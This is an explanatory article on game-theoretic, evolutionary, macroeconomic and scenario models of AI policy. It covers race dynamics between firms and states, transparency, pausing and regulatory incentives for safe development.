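# Scenario and simulation models of AI policy: how regulation, investment and international cooperation work together

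## What are the policy levers, and what kinds of model combine them?

Economists, computer scientists and security analysts build scenario and simulation models of AI policy to work out in advance what happens when governments regulate advanced artificial intelligence, fund its development or its safety, and cooperate with other governments over it. They use models because nobody can run the experiment in the real world. A government that passes a law, funds a laboratory and signs a treaty within a few years will have trouble telling afterwards which of them had which effect. In a model, an analyst can change one assumption and run everything again. The results depend on the analyst's assumptions, which vary widely between groups.

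### Regulation, investment and cooperation

A policy lever is something that a government, or a group of governments, can deliberately change. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, uses "lever" more broadly, for any tool an influential actor can use to shape advanced AI or other actors' decisions about it, so it also lists companies' testing policies, court rulings and street protests. Most of the government tools it lists fall under regulation, investment or international cooperation. A policy mix is a particular combination of settings for all three.

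Regulation means binding rules for those who build or use AI. A minimum safety standard bars any system that falls below a set level. Licensing requires developers to get permission in advance. Liability lets them act without permission but makes them pay for any harm that results, while transparency duties require them to disclose information such as test results or accidents. In a model, a standard removes some of a firm's options, liability makes them more expensive, licensing determines which firms may compete, and disclosure changes what competitors know about one another.

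The usual argument for such rules is that firms do not bear the full cost of the harm they may cause and know more about their products than the public does (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026). Common objections are that rules lag behind fast-moving technology, protect established firms and push activity into laxer countries. The economist George Stigler also argued in 1971 that regulated industries often end up steering their regulators. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, the 2026 paper by Carvão and colleagues, points out that policy can enable activity as well as restrict it, and funding is one way to do so.

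Investment can be public or private, and it can fund safety or capability (what AI systems are able to do). Governments spend directly through research grants and prizes. They also influence private spending through tax incentives or promises to buy products that do not exist yet. Private spending is a policy lever only to the extent that governments can influence it. Spending on safety and capability can also overlap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, report the argument that research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their makers intend) needs more capable systems, both to study and to help with the work. If that is right, some capability spending also advances safety.

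International cooperation can demand little or a great deal of governments. They can sign a shared statement, exchange information about dangers and safety methods, accept limits that others may check, or build something together, as European states did with the physics laboratory CERN. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which lets a government check whether the other side is keeping its word, from enforcement, which penalizes breaking it, for instance through economic sanctions. Which of these an agreement needs depends on what kind of game, in the game-theory sense, the governments are playing.

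### Equilibrium, the prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each actor's result, called its payoff, depends on what the others choose. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no actor can do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium may not be good for anyone, and the standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tested this game at the RAND Corporation in 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the prisoner's dilemma to express the view, which they reject, that a country should race to build AGI (AI at least as able as the best humans in every intellectual field). In each cell, country A's payoff comes first.

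| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Promising to hold back doesn't change the outcome, because each side would gain by breaking its promise.

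Change the payoffs and the logic changes with them:

| Coordination game (stag hunt) | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a stag hunt, each side does best to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. There are two equilibria, and mutual restraint is better for everyone, but each side has to trust the other to hold back. The name comes from Rousseau's story of two hunters who can catch a stag together, though either may leave to chase a hare. Of the coordination games, this is the one that matters for AI races.

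Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change three payoffs between the first table and the second. They cut the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1, because a race raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner as well. They cut the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring lasting dominance. Then they raise the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, arguing that cooperation and deterrence reduce the dangers. The third change matters most. Without it, racing alone and mutual restraint both have a payoff of 3, and a country that races never does worse than one that holds back and sometimes does better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) classes such a game as a weak prisoner's dilemma. So a reader who accepts that racing is dangerous and the prize uncertain, but doubts that cooperation would achieve much, has no reason yet to replace the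 first table with the second.

Taken at face value, the numbers in the second table make restraint the better bet for A if it thinks the chance that B will also hold back is more than one in three, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact numbers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the stag hunt, a joint stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is always worth 3, so a hunter should go for the stag only if he is more than 75% sure that his partner will too. Both are coordination games, but the stag hunt is far harder to solve because it requires more trust.

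In a coordination game such as the stag hunt, good information may be enough to prevent a race, because neither government wants to race if inspectors can show it that the other is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence would show each government that it could gain by cheating, so an agreement needs penalties that change the payoffs. A country that visibly holds back first gives its rival a reason to follow in the stag hunt, but an opening to exploit in a one-off dilemma. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that any remedy that works for the dilemma also works for the stag hunt. A government unsure which game it is in is therefore safer planning for the dilemma, if it can bear the burden of the penalties.

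Some races fit neither table at first sight. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players choose safe or unsafe development in each of many rounds. In any single round, unsafe play pays more whatever the other player does, and two unsafe players earn 2 each while two safe players earn 1 each. If there were only one round, both players should race, and there would be no dilemma. But the risk from unsafe play builds up over the rounds. Over a whole race, two safe players earn 59 for every 68 that two unsafe players would earn if nothing went wrong. Once the unsafe players' chance of losing everything passes about 13% (1 − 59/68), two safe players do better on average, though each player is still tempted to play unsafe in every round. Whether a race is a dilemma can therefore depend on the size of the risk, which nobody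 knows.

### Five families of model

Game-theoretic models specify the players, the order in which they move, their choices and their payoffs, and are then solved for one or more equilibria. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), a regulator announces minimum safety levels for two companies, one that builds a general-purpose AI system and one that adapts it to a particular use. The companies bargain over how to split the revenue, then the first builds the system and the second adapts it. If either walks away, both get nothing. The model takes policy as given. The regulator has no aims of its own and nobody can lobby it, so the model does not address Stigler's objection. Models of this type can show what a rule would do if a government adopted it and kept to it, but not whether any government would. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg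 and Koh, 2026) leaves government out entirely and models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI.

Evolutionary simulations model a population of developers who follow fixed strategies instead of calculating their best move, and successful strategies spread. The usual rule is replicator dynamics. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) explains that under this rule, a strategy's share of the population grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when it is below. The simplest form is dx/dt = x(π − π̄), where x is the strategy's share, π its payoff and π̄ the average payoff. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), the inputs are the number of rounds in the race, the final prize, a smaller benefit in each round that teams divide according to their speed, and the chance that an unsafe team suffers a disaster and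 loses its gains. The output is how common safe development becomes.

Such a simulation can represent regulation as a setting or include regulators as players. *Trust or Check?* (2026) treats the strength of punishment for unsafe developers as a number that the modeller sets, while *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) makes regulators a third set of players alongside users and developers. According to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), this family of models is biased because most of them assume an arms race or a winner-takes-all market, although laboratories could also share safety benchmarks or test one another's systems for weaknesses. Models that assume a race will tend to favour policies that stop it.

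Macroeconomic simulations track investment and automation through a whole economy. *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) links three modules. The first turns investment into effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), the second turns effective compute into automated tasks, and the third turns automation into output, part of which is reinvested in AI. Users set assumptions, such as how hard full automation is or how well human and machine work fit together, and the model projects growth, consumption, investment and automation over time. Users can also test policies. But a single hypothetical planner makes all the investment decisions to maximise consumption over time. The model therefore assumes complete cooperation, with no rivals, and cannot be used to estimate the value of cooperation.

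A written scenario describes one possible future, with or without a probability attached. The writers choose the starting conditions, the technical progress and usually the policies, and produce a chain of events. *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, is a recent example. A scenario can include all three policy levers, along with elections, spies and personal rivalries, which the equations in the other kinds of model leave out. However, there is no mechanical check that each event follows from the one before.

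In a tabletop exercise, organisers supply roles, rules and a starting situation, and players acting as governments and companies choose policies turn by turn. Chance can also affect the outcome. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes a game, Intelligence Rising, in which a dice roll usually helps decide the ending even after the players have agreed to slow down and kept to the agreement. The output is a record of what one group did, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the situation from those of the players.

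Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that policy simulations are useful for exposing side effects and evasive responses before a law takes effect, and should not be used for prediction. It seems fair to judge all five model families by that standard, at least until someone has checked their forecasts against events.

### What counts as a better outcome

Two models can agree on the facts and still reach different conclusions about a policy because they measure different outcomes. Fudenberg and Koh calculate the chance of disaster, though the firms in their model care about it only because it would end their profits. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, leaves out catastrophe and studies smaller failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. He measures the level of safety, the industry's profit and market welfare, which is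 defined in purely economic terms. He finds that competing firms generally spend more on safety than is best for their industry's combined profit, but a reader worried about extinction would be unlikely to consider that spending excessive.

A technology that raises growth can likewise lower total welfare. GATE reports output and consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the slang for a personal estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, models a planner who weighs consumption against human extinction. Suppose advanced AI would raise growth to 30% a year but also bring a continuing extinction risk that rises with consumption. In the baseline case, the planner would never develop it, although it would score very well in a model that counted only growth.

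The distribution of power is harder to quantify. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the danger that one state gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Their payoff tables combine this danger with catastrophe and economic benefit in the same figures, which hides a possible conflict between preventing catastrophe and preventing domination. A joint project between two governments might make catastrophe much less likely but leave those two in charge of everyone else.

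### Complements and substitutes

Two levers are complements when the gain from using both is greater than the sum of the gains from using each alone, and substitutes when it is less.

In an invented example, the chance of an AI disaster over ten years is 20% with no policy. Compulsory safety audits alone reduce it to 18%, because foreign rivals carry on without them. An international limit on computing power alone reduces it to 16%, because nobody inspects what firms do below the limit. The separate gains are 2 and 4 percentage points, or 6 in total. If both together reduce the risk to 8%, the joint gain is 12 points, more than 6, and the levers are complements. If both together reduce it only to 15%, the joint gain is 5 points, less than 6, and the levers are substitutes. A government may still have reason to use both substitutes, because the risk is lower than with either alone.

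Whether two levers count as complements or substitutes also depends on which outcome is measured. Suppose audits reduce annual economic growth by 0.3 percentage points, the limit reduces it by 0.4, and the two together reduce it by a full point. The levers that were complements for safety are then substitutes for growth. The units can matter too. If two levers each halve whatever risk remains, either alone cuts a 20% risk to 10%, and both together cut it to 5%. Measured in percentage points, they are substitutes, because the joint reduction of 15 points is smaller than the 20 points their separate reductions add up to. Yet each lever cuts the risk by the same proportion with or without the other, and the joint reduction is smaller only because the second lever has less risk left to halve.

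Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two levers that may be complements: deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's most dangerous AI projects, and cooperation. Deterrence would allow more time for safety work, and cooperation would produce more safety progress per year. Total progress is time multiplied by pace, so if each lever doubled one of them (these numbers are again invented), either alone would yield twice the progress and both together would yield four times. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that threats of sabotage could create enough hostility to prevent most cooperation, in which case the second doubling would not happen.

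## When would rival developers slow down without being told to?

An AI disaster would ruin the developers who caused it along with everyone else, so rivals have some reason to slow down even without government orders. Whether that reason is strong enough depends largely on how much the winner gains and what rivals can see of one another's work.

### Why knowing more about rivals can be dangerous

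*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

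A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ sets how much skill matters in the race. Skill mostly decides the outcome when μ is large, but a weak team can overtake a strong one by cutting corners when μ is small.

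A team that gives up a little safety is slightly more likely to win, but slightly more likely to cause a disaster if it does. If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, the two effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), capped at 1 (complete safety). Safety therefore falls as enmity (e) or the number of teams rises. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge.

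Their result on information is less obvious. For e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

With two teams, the race is safest when neither team knows any team's capability, including its own, and most dangerous when both teams know both capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when it is weak, so the winner will have cut corners only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak. With five teams, the field is so crowded that information matters much less.

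The ranking can also reverse. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest sharing more information when enmity and the importance of skill are both low, and more secrecy otherwise. This advice is hard to act on because nobody has measured either quantity for a real race.

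### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose how much care to take only once, so none of them can respond if another takes more. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Each firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, and the higher of the two capabilities is the frontier. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1.

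There is no danger while the frontier stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a risk of disaster at each moment, which may jump at the threshold and may rise further as the frontier moves beyond it. If a firm pauses, the danger from the capability it has already built lasts until the threshold catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to society.

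Until a disaster occurs, each firm earns exp(αA − βA′) at every moment, where A is its own capability and A′ is its rival's. α measures how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how fast its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance at the same pace. The firms discount future profits at a rate r.

Suppose both firms start at the threshold and, in the simplest case, face a constant hazard λ above it. If both pace, moving along the threshold at speed g, their profits grow at the rate g(α−β) and they run no risk. If both race, their profits grow at the full rate α−β, but the hazard works like an extra discount on the future. Racing together therefore raises profit growth by (1−g)(α−β) and the effective discount rate by λ. When λ is below (1−g)(α−β), both firms prefer the race, and no arrangement to pace forever can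 last, because either firm can secure at least the racing payoff by racing, whatever the other does.

Suppose a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race no matter what. If the firm drops to speed g, it gives up growth of (1−g)α in its own profit but escapes the hazard for as long as its lead lasts. Its rival's progress hurts it equally either way. So if λ is above (1−g)α, the firm does better by slowing for a while, and racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. This middle region has width (1−g)β, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other.

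With λ = 0.3, α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3, the outcome depends on g as follows. The payoffs are per unit of initial profit.

| Safety speed g | (1−g)(α−β) | (1−g)α | Payoff if both pace | Payoff if both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing only |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.455 | 0.435 | Both |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.476 | 0.435 | Pacing only |

The switches come at g = 0.7 and g = 0.85. Time in the model has no fixed unit, but if a discount rate of 3 stands for 10% a year, one unit is 30 years and a hazard of 0.3 is about 1% a year. On that reading, firms facing a 1% annual chance of ruin would keep racing until ruin came if safety progressed at only half their top speed. Threatening to race does not change this. Fudenberg and Koh show that where the threat is credible, it can sustain permanent pacing only if both firms already do better by pacing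 than by racing.

The paper sets g from outside the model, with no cost to anyone and no link to a budget. Reading the table as a case for safety funding, with money moving the firms from the top row to the bottom one, is therefore an interpretation. Lowering the hazard, λ, is the other way of making AI safer, but it can do harm in this model. At g = 0.8, cutting λ from 0.3 to 0.1 moves the firms from a region where they might pace at no risk to one where they race until disaster.

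Pacing also has to start early. If the firms are level but already above the threshold, they can return to safety only by pausing until the threshold catches up. During the pause they don't grow and are still exposed to the hazard. In the example with g = 0.8, they will pause only if they are less than about 0.034 above the threshold, a gap that two racing firms would open in about five years on the reading above. If the gap is larger, they keep racing because they would lose more by waiting than they would gain from safety.

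The table assumes that danger reaches its full level as soon as the frontier passes the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also study a linear hazard, equal to the distance above the threshold multiplied by a constant κ. Fast safety progress then does less to discourage racing, and safety research that almost keeps up with capability may fail to end the race. When g is close to 1, racing firms move past the threshold so slowly that the danger stays small for a long time. With the same α, β and r, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that racing remains an equilibrium for every κ up to 4, however close g comes to 1. For κ below 2, permanent pacing is never an equilibrium.

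In the middle region, each firm would prefer that both pace, but neither can make that happen alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader slows to the safe speed until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once, and this small loss is enough to rule out slowing down first.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about what happens when one firm slows down first. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, one company's credible commitment to caution should lead its competitors to slow down as well. The commitment has to be credible, however, and an article in Lawfare explains that no laboratory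 paused because none could be confident that the others would follow. It adds that a joint pause might violate antitrust law, so even firms willing to slow down together may need a government's permission.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that once the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. If so, a company's decision to race is weak evidence that it expects to be better off when somebody wins the race.

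### What rivals need to see

Up to this point, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that each firm sees its rival's capability at every moment. But real companies keep new models internal before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between building a capability and deploying it. A capability brings profit and risk, and becomes visible to the rival, only once it is deployed. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing therefore builds a lead of (1−g)L before its rival can react, and the rival can't undo that lead afterward.

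Pacing fails at any lag when g is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag when g is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, it holds only if the lag L is no longer than a critical value L*. With the numbers from the table and g = 0.8, L* is about 0.31, or more than nine years if firms discount at 10% a year, which is probably longer than any company could hide a model. At g = 0.71, just above the lower cutoff, L* falls to about 0.015, or five and a half months. Hidden progress therefore does the most damage to pacing when pacing is barely worthwhile to begin with.

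This suggests that transparency rules matter more for internal models than for released ones, which rivals can already examine. Fudenberg and Koh mention an outside evaluator embedded in the company, such as the evaluation group METR, as one way to shorten the lag. But racing by both firms remains an equilibrium at every lag, so even if a disclosure rule makes pacing possible, firms may still race.

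Faster detection of a rival's stop can hinder a slowdown. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop developing only once, permanently, and that learn of a rival's stop after a random delay. If the delay is very long, racing forever is an equilibrium, because a firm that stops gets no timely response. If the delay is short enough, every equilibrium ends in a stop under fairly mild conditions. This changes when each firm also suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. A firm then loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped if detection is fast, so it prefers to stop second. At intermediate levels of trust, shortening the delay can first destroy the equilibrium in which both stop at once and only later restore it, so a modest improvement in monitoring could be worse than none.

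*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, was about how capable a rival is rather than what it is doing. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) revises its findings on that question. The newer model keeps the capabilities, safety levels and enmity of the earlier one but drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. A state with score k against a rival's k′ wins with probability exp(mk)/(exp(mk) + exp(mk′)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the result is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the model approaches the earlier one.

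Publishing capabilities makes states compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but leads them to cut corners to get ahead if they turn out to be close. With capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6. In less decisive races a small lead is worth little, so even close rivals take care, and openness also reassures a laggard who would otherwise gamble. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness suits the early, uncertain stages of a technology and secrecy suits the final ones.

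Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War history. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about missiles they did not have. American planners believed they were far behind and rushed to build their own. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik was a public demonstration by a close rival, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. These cases fit the theory, but they were chosen to illustrate it. They also show that states hurried, while the model is about accident risk, which is harder to observe.

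An inspector could separate the two kinds of information by reporting only whether each developer was keeping to an agreed pace. Rivals would then know what they need to sustain pacing, but not exactly how close the race is. None of these models tests such a rule, but it seems a better starting point than treating transparency as a single quantity to raise or lower.

### Is the race between states a trust dilemma?

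Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states racing towards superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks) are in a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. They start from the assumptions of people who favour a race, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and put survival first. They argue that racing is a bad choice even under these assumptions.

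If superintelligence would give one state a decisive advantage, a rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to lead to war. A state could gain a decisive advantage only if its AI's capabilities grew extremely fast, since rivals could otherwise keep up, and developers are most likely to lose control when growth is fast. Even a state that kept control would give a few of its own people the same overwhelming power over their fellow citizens as it gained over its rivals. So each state should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and should race only if it expects the other to.

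In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table reverses these last two payoffs, which does not fit a trust dilemma.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. They also expect it to be feasible because the necessary data centres would be visible from outside, but they accept that distributed training or more efficient algorithms could change that.

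Another example in the same paper is much less encouraging. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control. If it abstains, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. The required level of trust ranges from 11% to 90% across the two examples, depending on how bad it is to be the only one who held back. Katzke and Futerman assume that states regard being at a rival's mercy as a worst case, so the higher figure seems closer to their premises.

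*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives a formula for when the trust-dilemma claim holds. The first country to reach AGI gets a prize worth A, and the other gets one worth B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that develops carefully while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5−x)(A−B). The race is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain exceeds c and a coordination game if it is smaller.

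Suppose, for illustration, that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.25 × 8 = 2, so the better choice depends on whether c is above or below 2. Katzke and Futerman in effect argue that c must be large whenever A − B is, because the features that make the prize decisive also make the race dangerous. That is a reasonable argument, but a government may believe otherwise. If it trusts its engineers and doubts that anyone would start a war over a data centre, it can expect A − B to be large and c to be small. It will then act as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the real danger.

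Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, in which AGI arrives at random and countries earn returns from ordinary AI until then. Cooperation is easier if careful development earns more in the meantime than racing does, and these earnings matter more when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, it appears best to start cooperating early.

### Four worlds and a 15% risk

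Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a loss of control would have to be before two self-interested states both paused work on superintelligence. The answer depends on four quantities. The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. C is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Technological uncertainty, σ, is meant to capture doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of the two states always wins in the formulas, so σ measures how much luck affects who wins. It is the inverse of Emery-Xu and colleagues' decisiveness parameter, m, so σ = 0.1 corresponds to m = 10.

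Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a risk it avoids by pausing. The four quantities determine which of four "worlds" the states end up in. In Preemption, the only equilibrium is a race. In Trust, the states face a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

For equal rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give a border between Preemption and Trust at C = 1.59 and a border between Trust and Safe Harmony at C = 8.86. A mutual pause can therefore hold once the gap between a safe defeat and loss of control is about 1.6 times the gap between victory and a safe defeat. A state would pause even against a racing rival only if that ratio were more than five times as high. Raising σ to 0.2 lowers the two borders to 0.76 and 2.16, and cutting W to 0.7 lowers them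 to 0.81 and 5.91. Persuading governments that the prize is smaller or less certain would therefore favor a pause, as would persuading them that the danger is greater.

When one developer is ahead, the laggard is the main obstacle to a joint pause. If the frontrunner would win an even contest 88% of the time, it pauses regardless of what the laggard does once C exceeds 1.35, but the laggard pauses too only when C exceeds 3.56. Values between the two produce Subversion, where the laggard can take advantage of the frontrunner's caution. Laggards can be less of a threat in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), where one that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

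The figure of 15% has a weak basis. Roussel and colleagues derive it from surveys in which, for example, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Those surveys asked about advanced AI in general. They did not ask how much of the danger comes from racing, or how much would remain if states took their time. Assigning 15% to racing and nothing to pausing treats the whole danger as a product of haste. Recalculating the borders for equal rivals, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, shows how much depends on this:

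| Risk when racing | Risk when pausing | Mutual pause can hold from | Pausing alone pays from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | C = 1.59 | C = 8.86 |
| 5% | 0% | C = 2.93 | C = 5.16 |
| 30% | 0% | C = 0.58 | C = 21.3 |
| 15% | 5% | C = 2.00 | C = 6.30 |

Every row contains a Trust world, so the main qualitative finding holds. The borders move a great deal, though, and they move in opposite directions when the racing risk changes, because in this model taking more risk means moving faster. The outcome therefore depends more on trust as the racing risk rises. At 30%, a mutual pause becomes attractive at a much lower cost, but a state that pauses alone faces a much faster rival and almost certainly loses.

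When both states "pause", the payoff formula still has one of them building superintelligence, safely and without any penalty for delay. This pause is a slower race with no accidents, which is more attractive than a moratorium that postpones the benefits for decades. A government impatient for those benefits would accept such a moratorium only if C were higher than the table gives.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and they cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes. Concern is rising, but none of this evidence gives a value of C to compare with 1.59. It also does not separate the cost of a catastrophe from its probability, which matters because only a higher cost makes both kinds of pause easier in their model.

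## When does regulation make AI development safer, and when does it backfire?

If rival developers won't slow down voluntarily, a government can order them to. Most models of such orders use evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread by imitation. Now and then, one member of the population compares its payoff with that of another picked at random. The larger the other's advantage, the more likely the first is to copy its strategy. Occasionally a member tries a strategy at random, so no strategy disappears permanently. The modeller then calculates the share of time the population spends on each strategy. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, traces the method to John Maynard Smith and George Price's 1973 study of animal contests. The method may suit a crowded market better than a race among a few large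 companies. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, concede that large AI companies may plan ahead more and imitate less than the method assumes.

### Three regions of risk

In the baseline model, from Han, Pereira and colleagues' *To regulate or not* (2019), two developers race to complete W rounds of work. A SAFE developer pays a cost c each round and moves at speed 1, while an UNSAFE developer pays nothing and moves at speed s > 1. In each round they divide a benefit b in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they tie. A developer that always ignores safety has a chance p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

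The paper's usual values are b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000. With p at 60% and nobody checking on the developers, a developer's average payoff per round is as follows.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 61 | 31 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but other values of p give other games. When the prize is far larger than everything else, two unsafe developers earn s(1−p) times as much as two safe ones, so safety is better for the pair once p exceeds 1 − 1/s, or 33% at s = 1.5. Copying leads the population to safe development only once p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78% at the same s. Below 33%, developers choose unsafe development, and it also earns them the most as a group. Above 78%, the danger is so great that they learn to be safe without a regulator. Between the two figures, they settle on unsafe development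 even though they would all be better off with safety, so Han and colleagues want regulation only in that range.

The dilemma region has two parts. Above about 67%, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which developing safely is a firm's best move as long as the others do too. If firms calculate their best move, a rule might therefore need to bring everyone to safe development only once. Below 67%, firms always have an incentive to cut corners, so the rule has to stay in place. Adding competitors extends the dilemma region upward, because one reckless firm is enough to beat all the careful ones. With many competitors, the region where firms choose safety without regulation disappears.

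In a very long race, the advice can reverse. The distant prize then matters less than the benefit in each round, and a safe developer takes the whole benefit whenever monitors catch its unsafe rival. Suppose W is a million, monitors catch unsafe work half the time, and the setback risk is 20%. Under the model's formulas, two unsafe developers each get about 1.2 per round and two safe ones each get 1.0, but a developer does better by being safe whatever its rival does. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should encourage risk-taking in such cases, for instance by monitoring less.

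All these conclusions count only the developers' own payoffs. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* partly defends this, arguing that many of the worst risks of advanced AI may hit its makers and immediate users first. But a government has to count everyone else too. If each setback also harmed outsiders by an amount equal to h times what a safe developer earns, safety would be better for society once p exceeded (s−1)/(s+h). With h = 10, an invented figure, the lower border of the dilemma region drops from 33% to about 4%. The region where risk-taking is "socially useful" may therefore be very small for the technologies that worry governments most.

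### Sanctions, rewards and signed promises

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers that can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. Punishing also slows the punisher. In the dilemma region, such sanctions reduce unsafe development, especially when they slow the target much more than the punisher, but they can work even when they slow both equally. If the loss of speed is large enough to stop both developers, neither wins the prize, and punishers have the advantage throughout the dilemma region.

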